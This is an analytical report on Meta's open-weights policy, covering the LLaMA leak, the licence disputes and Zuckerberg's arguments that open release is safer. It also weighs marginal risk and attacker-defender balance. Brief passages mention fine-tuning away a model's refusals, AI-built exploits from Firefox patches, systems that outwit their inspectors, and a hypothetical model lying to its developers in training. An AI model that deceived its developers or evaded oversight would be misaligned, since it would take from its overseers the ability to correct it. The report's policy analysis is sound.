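# Meta's open-weights policy and its limits for superintelligent models

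## Open weights, Meta's models and the question about its policy

Since 2023, Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has let outsiders download most of the large language models it has launched. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defended this practice at length. He has also said that Meta may not extend it to every future model, particularly "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people in most intellectual work, though Meta gives no test for whether a model qualifies. Since April 2026 the company has kept its strongest models to itself and published weaker or older ones.

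### What a developer gives away with the weights

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, the weights. The program turns a passage of text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication by the weights, and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. Most of the expense goes into finding the weights, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. The program matters much less. A reader commenting on LWN's *Zuckerberg* (2024), a post on a Linux news site, estimated its length at about a thousand lines of C.

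A model's weights are stored as files. At two bytes per weight, a model with 65 billion weights takes up roughly 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

With a closed model, the developer keeps those files on its own servers. Everyone else uses the model through a product such as a chatbot, or through an API, which lets outside software send requests and receive answers. The developer can log the requests, refuse some of them, ban a customer, or change the model overnight. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the files, usually under a licence with some conditions, and the developer loses those controls.

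Anyone who has the model's files can run it privately, so a hospital can use it on patient records that never leave the building, and a fraudster can use it with nobody watching. They can also alter the model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model a rare language or an area of law, and it can also make the model stop refusing dangerous requests. Some developers sell fine-tuning through an API, but they see the examples and keep the resulting model on their own machines.

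Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is less clear-cut because API customers can do it too. A developer can forbid them to and close the accounts of those it catches, but someone with the weights can generate as much output as their hardware allows and read the full probabilities behind every word. Meta used distillation to train its small Muse Glimmer models on the outputs of its larger Muse Spark, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026). Finally, a downloaded model keeps working for as long as someone has a machine to run it, whereas companies retire old models from their APIs, sometimes to the dismay of customers who built on them.

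These freedoms are why open weights attract both support and concern. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA (2024), supported making the weights of powerful models widely available because small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals can build on them. It recommended monitoring but no mandatory restrictions for the time being. According to a summary by the sustainable-development institute IISD, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models than with others.

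Release is also permanent. Once strangers hold copies, the developer cannot find them all, let alone delete them, and nobody has to switch to a safer version if it publishes one. *Beyond the binary*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, says that "once released, they cannot be contained" and proposes tiers of access instead of a choice between open and closed, with each step towards openness depending on demonstrated safety. Permanence matters more because a developer rarely knows everything a model can do on the day of release. Users find new abilities afterwards, and some add them by fine-tuning. The developer has to decide without that knowledge and cannot reverse the release once it learns more.

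A company therefore cannot close a model once it has released the weights, so "closing" Meta's AI can only mean withholding the weights of future models.

### Why people dispute the words "open source"

Meta usually calls its downloadable models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of that term for software, has objected since 2023. Its definition rules out licences that discriminate against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavour. The Initiative considered that the licence for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, did both. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s Llama 2 license falls short of open source definition* (2023) reported that users could not train other language models with Llama 2, and that any service with more than 700 million monthly users needed special permission from Meta. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is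 not Open Source* welcomed the wider access but described the product as "resources available to some users under some conditions".

The dispute continued over later licences. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* listed further restrictions in the Llama 3 series, including the exclusion of people in the European Union. A commenter on the Open Source Initiative's forum pointed to similar wording about Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

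A second dispute is over which components a developer must release for a model to count as open source. Open-source software comes with source code, the human-readable text from which a computer builds the working program. A reader of LWN suggested that a language model's training data corresponds to source code, its training procedure to the build instructions, and its weights to the finished machine code. On that analogy, Meta gives away a program that people may patch but could not rebuild. The Initiative's separate definition for AI, published in 2024, accordingly requires information about the training data as well as freedom of use. LWN itself was milder, saying that Llama's open-source status was "debatable at best" but that Llama was more open than many of the alternatives.

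The licence makes little difference to safety, since it restrains only people who care about breaking it. It matters more for interpreting what Meta has promised. A company that promises to keep its AI "open source", but uses its own definition of the term, could restrict the permitted uses considerably and still say it had kept its promise. "Open-weight" describes what Meta has released more accurately.

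### From LLaMA to Muse

Meta announced its first LLaMA model in February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta approved them case by case. Within days someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread over BitTorrent, a system for sharing files directly between users. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that this was the most capable model yet to become publicly available, and that it matched or beat much larger systems such as OpenAI's GPT-3 on standard tests. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process and defended the release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness.

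Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in "the worst place of all", with a model still relatively closed to the general public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it. The newsletter item *Runaway LLaMA* gave the example of Stanford researchers who had fine-tuned LLaMA into Alpaca, a version that followed instructions, but withheld its weights while they talked to Meta, which criminals could not be expected to do.

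The leak also led to an early official request for a release rule. In a letter dated 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), asked Zuckerberg nine questions. They granted that open models help outside researchers find flaws and keep a few firms from dominating the field. But they criticized Meta for releasing LLaMA without, as far as they could see, any meaningful assessment of the risks, and they pointed out that once public it would "always be available to bad actors". In their sixth question, they asked whether Meta had policies or guidelines for when a model should not be made public, for instance because it was highly capable at particular tasks. Meta published such a framework in February 2025.

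Meanwhile, Meta had moved towards more openness. It released Llama 2 in July 2023 to nearly anyone who accepted the licence, including businesses. On 23 July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, and presented it as the first open model at the frontier, meaning about the highest general capability then available. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 810 gigabytes. That is fairly easy to store, but running the model at that precision takes more memory than a server with eight 80-gigabyte AI chips has, so being able to download a model of this size doesn't mean being able to use it.

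Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and the models disappointed. Critics alleged that the training data contained answers to the tests on which Meta had reported its scores. Fortune (2026) quoted a former Meta AI executive's denial: "that's simply not true and we would never do that". According to Matthew Urwin's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*, the models left Meta trailing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

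Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding the organisation. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer (Fortune, 2026). That month Meta announced in an internal memo that Wang would lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which combined the company's AI teams. In August Meta split the division into four groups, including TBD Lab, which was responsible for the main language models. Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, announced in November that he was leaving to start his own company. In their 2023 letter, the senators had cited him as saying that open models were key to Meta's commercial success.

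The division released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 through Meta's website and app and a private API preview. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it Meta's first model without open weights. That is true of the flagships since Llama 2, but Meta never meant to make the original LLaMA's weights public. Zuckerberg said the same day that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a laptop, with open weights.

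The main statements and documents of policy from these years are as follows.

| Date | Statement or document |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Interview in which Zuckerberg discusses when Meta might not release a model |
| 23 July 2024 | Zuckerberg's letter "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" |
| February 2025 | Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg's letter on "personal superintelligence" |
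| April 2026 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 of the framework |
| 8 April 2026 | Zuckerberg's post on Threads about open models in the Muse family |
| July 2026 | Zuckerberg's opinion piece in the *Wall Street Journal* |
| 10 August 2026 | Zuckerberg's 6,500-word essay on American open-source AI |
| By October 2026 | Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, the framework's new name |

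### Opening now and closing later

Together, Meta's statements suggest a policy of releasing today's models openly while intending to withhold models above some level of capability. The idea predates the Llama models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the reasoning for it, and what seems to be its main weakness, in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*.

Bostrom separated the short-term effects of openness from the long-term ones. He argued that software and knowledge of algorithms are non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, so publishing what already exists spreads the benefits at little cost. He had reservations about some applications, such as military ones, but from a near-term perspective he judged almost any increase in openness desirable.

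Bostrom's long term begins with the approach of human-level or superintelligent AI, when the balance between the benefits and risks of openness changes. Developers then face what he called the control problem, which is how to build an AI that does what its designers intend. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leaders in the race are closer together. If a finished system needs six more months of work before anyone can control it reliably, a developer far ahead of the field can take that time, but one that is barely ahead would lose its lead to a less careful competitor. The same applies to any safety measure that makes a system slower or weaker. Bostrom recognised that openness also makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. But for someone whose priority is to avoid existential catastrophe, he thought the effects of a tighter race were negative on balance.

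If the dangerous stage is still far off, whatever a developer publishes now will have spread widely by then anyway, so early openness does little harm. A project might therefore "start out open and then switch to a closed development policy" as that stage approaches, and get the short-term benefits of openness without the long-term harms.

Bostrom had source code and published research in mind, and his argument only partly fits weights. Weights are a finished product that people can use without understanding the research behind them, so serious misuse could begin well before anyone has to worry about controlling a superintelligence. The time for switching may also be short. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported an estimate by the UK's AI security institute that the leading open models trailed the strongest closed models by four to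 seven months in cyber capabilities. If that gap is typical, a developer of open models might have less than a year between seeing a dangerous ability in someone else's closed model and having to decide whether to publish its own model with the same ability.

Bostrom saw a weakness in the option to switch from open to closed. People favour openness largely because they hope it will keep advanced AI from becoming the property of a few, and a developer that remains free to close at the critical time gives them no assurance of that. In his words, a reversible policy of openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI". A commitment is credible when others have reason to believe it, either because breaking it would be visible and harmful to whoever made it or because keeping it is in their interest. He also warned that early openness can become a norm, or lead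 to undertakings that a developer cannot easily back out of, in which case the switch may not happen when it should. In a note he added that if going from closed to open is easier than the reverse, starting out open may carry an important opportunity cost.

"Open now, close later" therefore contains two promises, one to keep releasing open models and one to withhold dangerous ones. Much of the argument about Meta conflates them, but they need to be judged separately because the same act can count differently for each. When Meta keeps a model closed, it may be doing so to protect revenue, which would be little evidence of how it would treat a dangerous model that it had commercial reasons to publish. A long run of open releases is evidence that Meta will go on releasing models, but not that it would stop in time. The promises also conflict, because a firmer commitment to openness makes it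 harder to believe that Meta will close, while keeping the discretion to close gives less assurance to anyone who builds on its models. Breaking the second promise is also harder to remedy, since Meta can release withheld weights later but cannot undo the release of a dangerous model.

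## Meta's 2024 argument for open release

Zuckerberg published his letter "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. The letter had a political purpose as well as a commercial one. Time reported that lawmakers in California and Washington were considering bills that would limit which models companies like Meta could release openly, and that many of the investors and executives who praised the letter were campaigning against such limits.

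Zuckerberg began with the history of Unix, an operating system that large technology companies each developed in their own closed versions. Linux, an open-source alternative, first attracted developers because it was cheaper and they could modify it. It eventually became better than the closed versions too, and it now runs most cloud servers and phones. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop in the same way. He argued separately that open release was good for developers, for Meta and for the world.

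### Good for developers

By developers Zuckerberg meant the organisations that build products on top of a model. His argument about them runs roughly as follows.

1. Organisations want to adapt models to their own needs, by fine-tuning them or distilling them into smaller ones.
2. They do not want to depend on a vendor that can change its model, alter its terms or stop serving them.
3. Many hold data that they cannot send to another company's servers.
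4. They want models that are cheap to run.
5. They want to invest in the long-term standard, and open models are improving faster than closed ones.

Therefore open models serve developers better than closed ones.

The first four premises describe what customers want, and hardly anyone disputes them. On cost, Meta said a developer could run Llama 3.1 405B on its own hardware for about half the price of using OpenAI's GPT-4o. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) listed similar advantages a few months before the letter. But it also cautioned that developers of open models generally lack the feedback and usage logs that help closed developers improve theirs, which bears on the fifth premise.

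The comparison with Linux is also incomplete. Linux improves because its maintainers merge outsiders' changes into the main version. The journalist McKay pointed out in *The Illusion of Open Source AI* that people had made thousands of variants of models like Llama, but that no streamlined process existed for merging their improvements back into the original. Developers therefore depend on Meta to train the next generation, although they can keep using the models they have already downloaded if Meta changes its mind about open release.

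All of this could remain true of a model far above human ability. Hospitals and criminals would both want to run such a model privately, even more than they want to run Llama privately. The argument shows that there is demand for open weights however capable the model is, but it doesn't show whether anyone should meet that demand.

### Good for Meta

The argument from Meta's own interest matters more to the credibility of its policy, since a company is likelier to keep doing what pays.

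6. Meta must always have access to the best technology, without a rival restricting what it builds. Apple already restricts Meta in this way, because it controls the iPhone's operating system and takes a cut of revenue through its App Store.
7. Llama will stay competitive only if many others use it, because they then build tools, efficiency improvements and chip optimisations around it.
8. AI development will remain so competitive that releasing any one model gives away little.
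9. Meta does not sell access to models, so releasing them does not undercut its revenue.
10. Meta has gained from openness before, for instance by saving billions of dollars after it published its data-centre designs and suppliers standardised on them.

Therefore Meta benefits from releasing its models.

The Apple example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Zuckerberg drew, because Meta could avoid depending on a rival's model by building a good closed model of its own. The case for publishing the model depends on the seventh premise, that outsiders' work on Llama is worth more to Meta than exclusive use of the model. McKay doubted that this would hold and gave Apple's WebKit as a counterexample. Apple released this browser software as open source, and Google used it to build a browser with a far larger market share than Apple's.

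Skeptics quoted in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to upend the field by giving away a powerful model. Their view is closer to a blunt version of Zuckerberg's reasoning than an objection to it. A company that is behind and earns its money elsewhere gains when its rivals' main product becomes cheap.

The argument therefore depends on Meta's position. In July 2024, Llama 3.1 was roughly level with rival models, so releasing it gave competitors little advantage. If Meta were the first to build a model far above human ability, the eighth premise would be false, and releasing the model would give competitors an enormous advantage. The ninth premise no longer holds, since Meta now sells access to its models.

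Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a compact way to see what is missing. In his model of release decisions, a private laboratory maximises

*U = π − χJ*

where *π* is its profit from a release policy, *J* is the total harm that follows, discounted over time, and *χ* is the share of that harm which the laboratory itself bears. Zuckerberg's premises about Meta all concern *π*. If *χ* is small, a company can profit from a release that leaves society worse off. It can also lose its reason to release a harmless model when its business changes.

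### The forecast that Llama would lead

Zuckerberg expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025, but Llama 4, released that year, trailed its main rivals.

Open models as a group did better. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best of them trailed the best models overall by about three months on its general index of capability. For early 2026 it put the lag behind closed models at about four months. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the larger figure may be closer to the truth.

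The developers who kept the gap between open and closed models small were mostly Chinese. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, open models' lag peaked at nearly ten months around December 2024, then shrank to between two and three and a half months as DeepSeek, Kimi, Z.AI and MiniMax began releasing models close to the frontier. Zuckerberg was therefore right that competition would stay close but wrong about who would lead. Both points matter to his safety argument, which relies on everyone having models of about the same generation.

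### Good for the world

The third part of the letter contains the case for safety.

11. Open release spreads the benefits of AI and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies.
12. AI can do harm unintentionally, from bad health advice to a system that pursues its goals at humanity's expense, and most people's worries are of this kind. Open models are safer here because many people can inspect them.
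13. AI can also do harm because someone uses it to. Models learn from information already on the internet, so the starting point should be whether a model enables more harm than a search engine does.
14. In future, individuals may be able to use models to create entirely new harms. Larger actors with more computing power can then check smaller bad actors, as long as everyone has access to similar generations of models.
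15. Closing American models would not keep them from states like China, which would steal the weights.

Therefore open-source AI will be safer than the alternatives.

Meta concludes only that open AI is safer than closed AI. Even if every premise of its argument is true, open AI could still be too dangerous to build.

### Whether outside scrutiny prevents accidents

Open weights do help outsiders find flaws. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that some research on models' internal workings requires direct access to the weights, and that testers can rehearse attacks with the tools real attackers would use. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which releases open-weight models.

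However, finding flaws makes open-source software more secure only if someone fixes them and users install the fixes. Nobody can make users of open weights install a fix, and Tse and colleagues point out that if many applications depend on a few open models, all those applications inherit the same flaws. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards even when the person doing it means no harm. Outsiders who have only the weights can't see what went into making them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a rigorous science of managing these risks needs openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights.

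Zuckerberg applied the same reasoning to catastrophic accidents, including those in which people lose control of an AI system. There is very little evidence on either side. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework because they saw no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, and Kapoor and colleagues set aside what they called speculative takeover scenarios. The lack of evidence that openness does harm is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't support Zuckerberg's stronger claim that openness makes such accidents significantly less likely.

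For that to be true, somebody has to notice the problem in time to correct it. This is realistic for bad health advice, which does harm gradually and in many places. It is much less realistic for a system that can outwit the people inspecting it, particularly when thousands of people run separate copies and no one can shut them all down. Zuckerberg restated his position in August 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, responded by asking why Meta thought that it or anyone could control something exponentially smarter. Platformer objected that Zuckerberg had redefined AI safety as a matter of who holds power over AI systems instead of whether anyone can control them. Aguirre's question is just as hard for closed developers to answer, which is why he wants a pause on advanced AI and not merely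 closed weights.

### The search engine and marginal risk

Zuckerberg's comparison with a search engine is a simple application of marginal risk, a standard that many researchers accept. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with a baseline, such as existing technology or closed models. Withholding a model protects nobody if the model only repeats what an encyclopaedia already contains about a pathogen.

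Kapoor and colleagues, who included Joelle Pineau of Meta, turned this idea into six steps. An analyst should identify a specific threat, establish how much of that risk exists without open models, describe existing defences, look for evidence that open models add to the risk, assess how easily defences could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete.

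They also worked through two cases, which show that the marginal risk standard does not always favour release. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because tools for this had existed for years and defenders could use them too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had already made these much easier to produce, many of the models could run on a phone, and good defences were hard to find.

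By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk. In industry, the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) also included heightened marginal risk among the features that make a risk suitable for a company's safety framework. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers gave marginal risk more weight than in the company's earlier releases because they could do little once the weights were public.

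Whether a release seems to add much risk depends on the baseline. If a developer compares each new model with the models already available and accepts 10% more risk each time, the risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times what it was, though no single release looked alarming. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern and notes that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says it would be "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy" to make open releases depend on comparison with a developer's previous open release.

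Comparing a model's risk with that of competitors' models has the same defect. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of thirteen organisations with safety frameworks, including Meta, referred to such comparisons in some form. They doubted that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. They added that two models with different strengths might be more dangerous together than either alone, which a model-by-model comparison would miss. Aviation also has an advantage over AI because the US regulator, not each company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

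Zuckerberg's baseline avoids this creep, since a search engine does not become more dangerous each time someone releases a model. But it measures the wrong thing as models improve. A search engine's user must still understand the documents it returns, notice what is missing and carry out the task, while a capable model can supply much of that skill. A model far above human ability would exceed a search engine in nearly every respect, so a developer who applied the comparison honestly would find an enormous marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues warned that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks and does not cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

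Zuckerberg partly conceded the point when he acknowledged that individuals might one day use AI to create entirely new harms. From there, his case depends on the fourteenth premise.

### Whether larger actors can check smaller ones

Zuckerberg based his view of the balance of power on Meta's experience with its social networks, where the company's larger AI systems identify and stop attackers who often use smaller ones. He expected governments and big institutions to do the same for society as a whole.

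Besides its computing power, Meta has the advantage of owning Facebook, the platform where the attack happens. It sees every post, sets the rules and can delete an account. No government can monitor and control every computer in its country this way, let alone the air through which a virus spreads.

Meta's argument also depends on the larger actors wanting to protect people. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to entrench their power. He added that AI-powered attacks were a much greater danger to countries with young institutions and few resources. Those countries may have no larger actor able to help them.

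Andrea Miotti, the director of the campaign group Control AI, raised the problem that some attacks are easier to carry out than to defend against. He told Time that for catastrophic dangers, "offense needs only to get lucky once". A virus can kill within days, while deploying a treatment can take years. Extra computing power might help people design the treatment sooner, but they still have to test, manufacture and deliver it.

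The number of attackers matters too. If defenders stop 999 attempts in every thousand and people make ten thousand attempts, about ten succeed. A society can live with that many frauds but not that many engineered epidemics. In his August 2026 restatement, Zuckerberg exempted biological threats from the strategy. A critic in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* argued that a strategy that needs an exception for the most dangerous use cannot be very reliable for others, such as cyberattacks.

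Cybersecurity is the best test of Zuckerberg's argument so far, because attackers and defenders both already use capable models. His argument also has real merit there. Researchers use "offence-defence balance" to mean how easy attacking is relative to defending, though *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of the term, including the extent of damage and the difficulty of each side's task. It recommends asking how AI shifts the balance instead of which side it favours overall. AI seems to affect finding a flaw differently from getting everyone to install the fix.

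AI can greatly help defenders find flaws. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes how the Firefox team scanned the browser with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before defenders know about it. In the past, an attacker could spend months looking for just one. In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla argues that attackers will gradually lose their long-term advantage if machines make all such flaws easy to find. However, Mozilla had a head start because it got early access to a closed model that attackers could not download. Its success is therefore better evidence for giving defenders a model first than for giving it to everyone at once.

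Publishing a fix exposes users who have not yet updated, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out where the flaw was. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches without human help. An open-weight model can do this too. In an October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used Z.AI's GLM 5.3 to build working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not reached users. A small criminal group can afford that, and Mozilla's greater resources do not protect people whose browsers are out of date.

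Many defenders are always late in this sense. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that research on the balance between attackers and defenders assumes organisations take their cyber risk seriously and can improve their defences in time. A large share of companies do neither. They invest little in security, and attackers will be able to use AI to find more of their weaknesses faster.

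The open-model advocate Nathan Lambert had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, because GLM 5.3 had reached a comparable level and not much seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it", and thought that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive period of adjustment. He also stressed that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. The Firefox exploit, for example, works only if the victim visits the attacker's website.

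Commey's model shows why timing matters so much. Suppose a developer gives selected defenders a model *τ* years before releasing it to the public. The defenders deploy it at an average rate *μ*, and sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute at an average rate *λ*, so that the average waits are 1/*μ* and 1/*λ* years. The chance that a defender has its protection in place before the attackers have a substitute and before the public release is

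*μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))*

With Commey's illustrative baseline values, *μ* = 2.5 and *λ* = 0.95, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, it succeeds 11% of the time, and a longer head start barely raises those odds. Immediate release sets *τ* to zero, so there is no chance of an exclusive head start.

None of this refutes Zuckerberg's argument for the models of 2024, and the evidence on cybersecurity is still mixed. But his premise holds only if computing power translates into protection before the damage is done. That condition would matter much more for a model far above human ability, because people would be relying on AI systems they do not fully understand to stop other people's AI systems, and they might not be able to recover from a single failure.

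### Weights that states would steal

Zuckerberg's last safety premise answered people who wanted to close American models to keep them from China. He wrote that China was good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies were far from making theft difficult. He thought a world of closed models would leave big companies and America's adversaries with the best AI while universities and small businesses went without. McKay quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who strongly agreed and wrote that China almost certainly already had all of Silicon Valley's most advanced technology.

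McKay replied that only a handful of companies can build frontier models, so it doesn't matter how badly most technology companies protect their secrets. He also argued that China's recent advances had drawn mainly on open models such as Llama, not on stolen ones. Miotti told Time that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can easily steal advanced AI, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free".

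There is a better version of Zuckerberg's argument than these replies allow for, and Commey's paper supplies it. Withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get something similar. Suppose a model is worth *q* to an actor who would otherwise find a substitute at rate *λ*, whether by theft, by distillation or from a competitor. After *t* years, an immediate release has added

*q × e^(−λt)*

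to what that actor could expect to have anyway. The surer a state is to steal the model, the less the release gives it. With Commey's baseline rates, after one year a release has added about 0.39*q* for sophisticated attackers and 0.50*q* for defenders, who are slower to find substitutes. If all the attackers were capable thieves and the model was equally useful to both sides, release would add more to defence.

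But petty criminals and lone fanatics cannot steal a model from Meta's data centres. For them, *λ* is close to zero and release adds nearly all of *q*. Release gives everybody a model that theft might have given to only one government. The argument also fails if attackers are slower than defenders to find substitutes, or if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders followed by public release in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. He makes clear that these percentages are not probabilities, and they shift considerably with the range of assumptions. He concludes that the security half of Meta's argument still needs evidence, because additional users add protection only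 when they deploy the model.

His model cannot determine whether superintelligent systems should be released openly, because the harm from an irreversible catastrophe is one of its inputs. If that harm is set high enough, controlled access is the better choice however quickly adversaries find substitutes. The ease of stealing a superintelligent system's weights would be a reason to secure them properly, or to delay building the system until someone can.

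### No capability at which release would stop

Zuckerberg's letter did not name a capability at which Meta would stop releasing weights. Two of his premises suggest possible limits. A developer might withhold a model that helped attackers far more than a search engine does, or one so far ahead of its rivals that release would give away a great advantage. Zuckerberg drew neither conclusion. Once models can cause new harms, his case for release rests on his balance-of-power argument, which makes wide access more important as models grow stronger and, read literally, also applies to superintelligence.

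A more cautious defence of open weights depends on the strongest models being closed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that closed models were about six months ahead of open ones and would probably stay there. If closed AI were under control and open AI turned out to be dangerous, people would have those six months to prepare, and the balance would lean towards defence even afterwards. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar lag in cyber capabilities in October 2026. If Llama had become the most advanced model in the industry, as Zuckerberg forecast, and Meta had kept publishing the weights, there would have been no stronger closed models to provide early warning.

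Zuckerberg still makes the balance-of-power argument, and in August 2026 he called it "the foundation of safety" in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. But by July 2025 he had added a reservation about which models Meta would open-source, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*.

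## What Zuckerberg has said about models Meta might not release

Zuckerberg's July 2024 letter contains no exception for dangerous models, but he had described one in an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 18 April 2024. He called Meta "very pro open source" but said, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do". He said Meta would consider each release separately. If a model showed some "qualitative change" in what it could do, and Meta felt that open-sourcing it would be irresponsible, he said Meta would not do so.

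### Harms that Meta could not mitigate

Patel asked what sort of change Zuckerberg had in mind. Zuckerberg found this hard to answer in the abstract. He said that any product can behave badly and that this is acceptable as long as the company can mitigate it, so the question for a new model is "what things would we not be able to mitigate". He was thinking of social media, where Meta had sorted the harmful things people do into 18 or 19 categories and built AI systems to detect them. He expected to have a similar list for language models eventually.

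Patel pointed out that this test is hard to apply to open weights because anyone who has them can fine-tune away the model's refusals. He imagined someone showing a future model a Petri dish and asking why their smallpox sample hadn't grown. Zuckerberg agreed and said people acting in bad faith would try to remove the protections. But he thought it could be just as bad if one institution had far more powerful AI than everyone else.

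Zuckerberg's concession affects how early his test would stop a release. If "mitigate" means making a model behave well for ordinary users, almost any model passes. If it means preventing a determined person from getting dangerous help, a model fails once it can give such help, unless something outside the model, such as a stock of vaccines, offsets the danger. Zuckerberg didn't choose between these meanings. On bioweapons, he suggested leaving certain knowledge out of a model's training and acknowledged that a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if nobody else had AI to balance them.

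Patel also asked about a model that lied to its developers during training. Zuckerberg said it would be hard to tell deception from hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact. He worried more about people using models to spread misinformation. Meta would consider what it and outside researchers had observed, work out what it could mitigate, and decide whether to open-source the model. He was optimistic that Meta could open-source its models "for the foreseeable future". But most outside researchers can study a model's weights only after Meta has released them, so their findings would mainly concern the previous model and might not reveal a new ability in the next one.

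Near the end of the interview, Patel said he wished Meta, like other developers, had a written framework specifying in advance what would stop an open release. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risk, but Meta was then concentrating on harms such as fraud and violence, which he expected to remain the main problem for the next generation of models and perhaps the one after. Meta published its framework ten months later.

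### When openness stops paying

Zuckerberg made a second, commercial reservation in the same interview. Patel asked whether Meta would open-source a model if it had spent $10 billion on it and established that it was totally safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah", Zuckerberg replied. Meta expected to spend tens of billions of dollars or more on running AI, so it would save billions if outsiders found a way to run the models 10% more cheaply.

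Zuckerberg could imagine Meta not releasing a model if it became "more of the product itself". Meta does not open-source its products, such as the code for Instagram, and giving away a model that was itself the product would turn Meta's own business into a commodity. He called that a "trickier economic calculation" but didn't think Meta was in that position yet.

By April 2024 Zuckerberg had given two separate reasons for keeping a model closed, one commercial and one about harm. The commercial reason is easier for outsiders to check, because they can see whether Meta has started charging for its models. They would know that Meta had found a harm it couldn't mitigate only if Meta told them.

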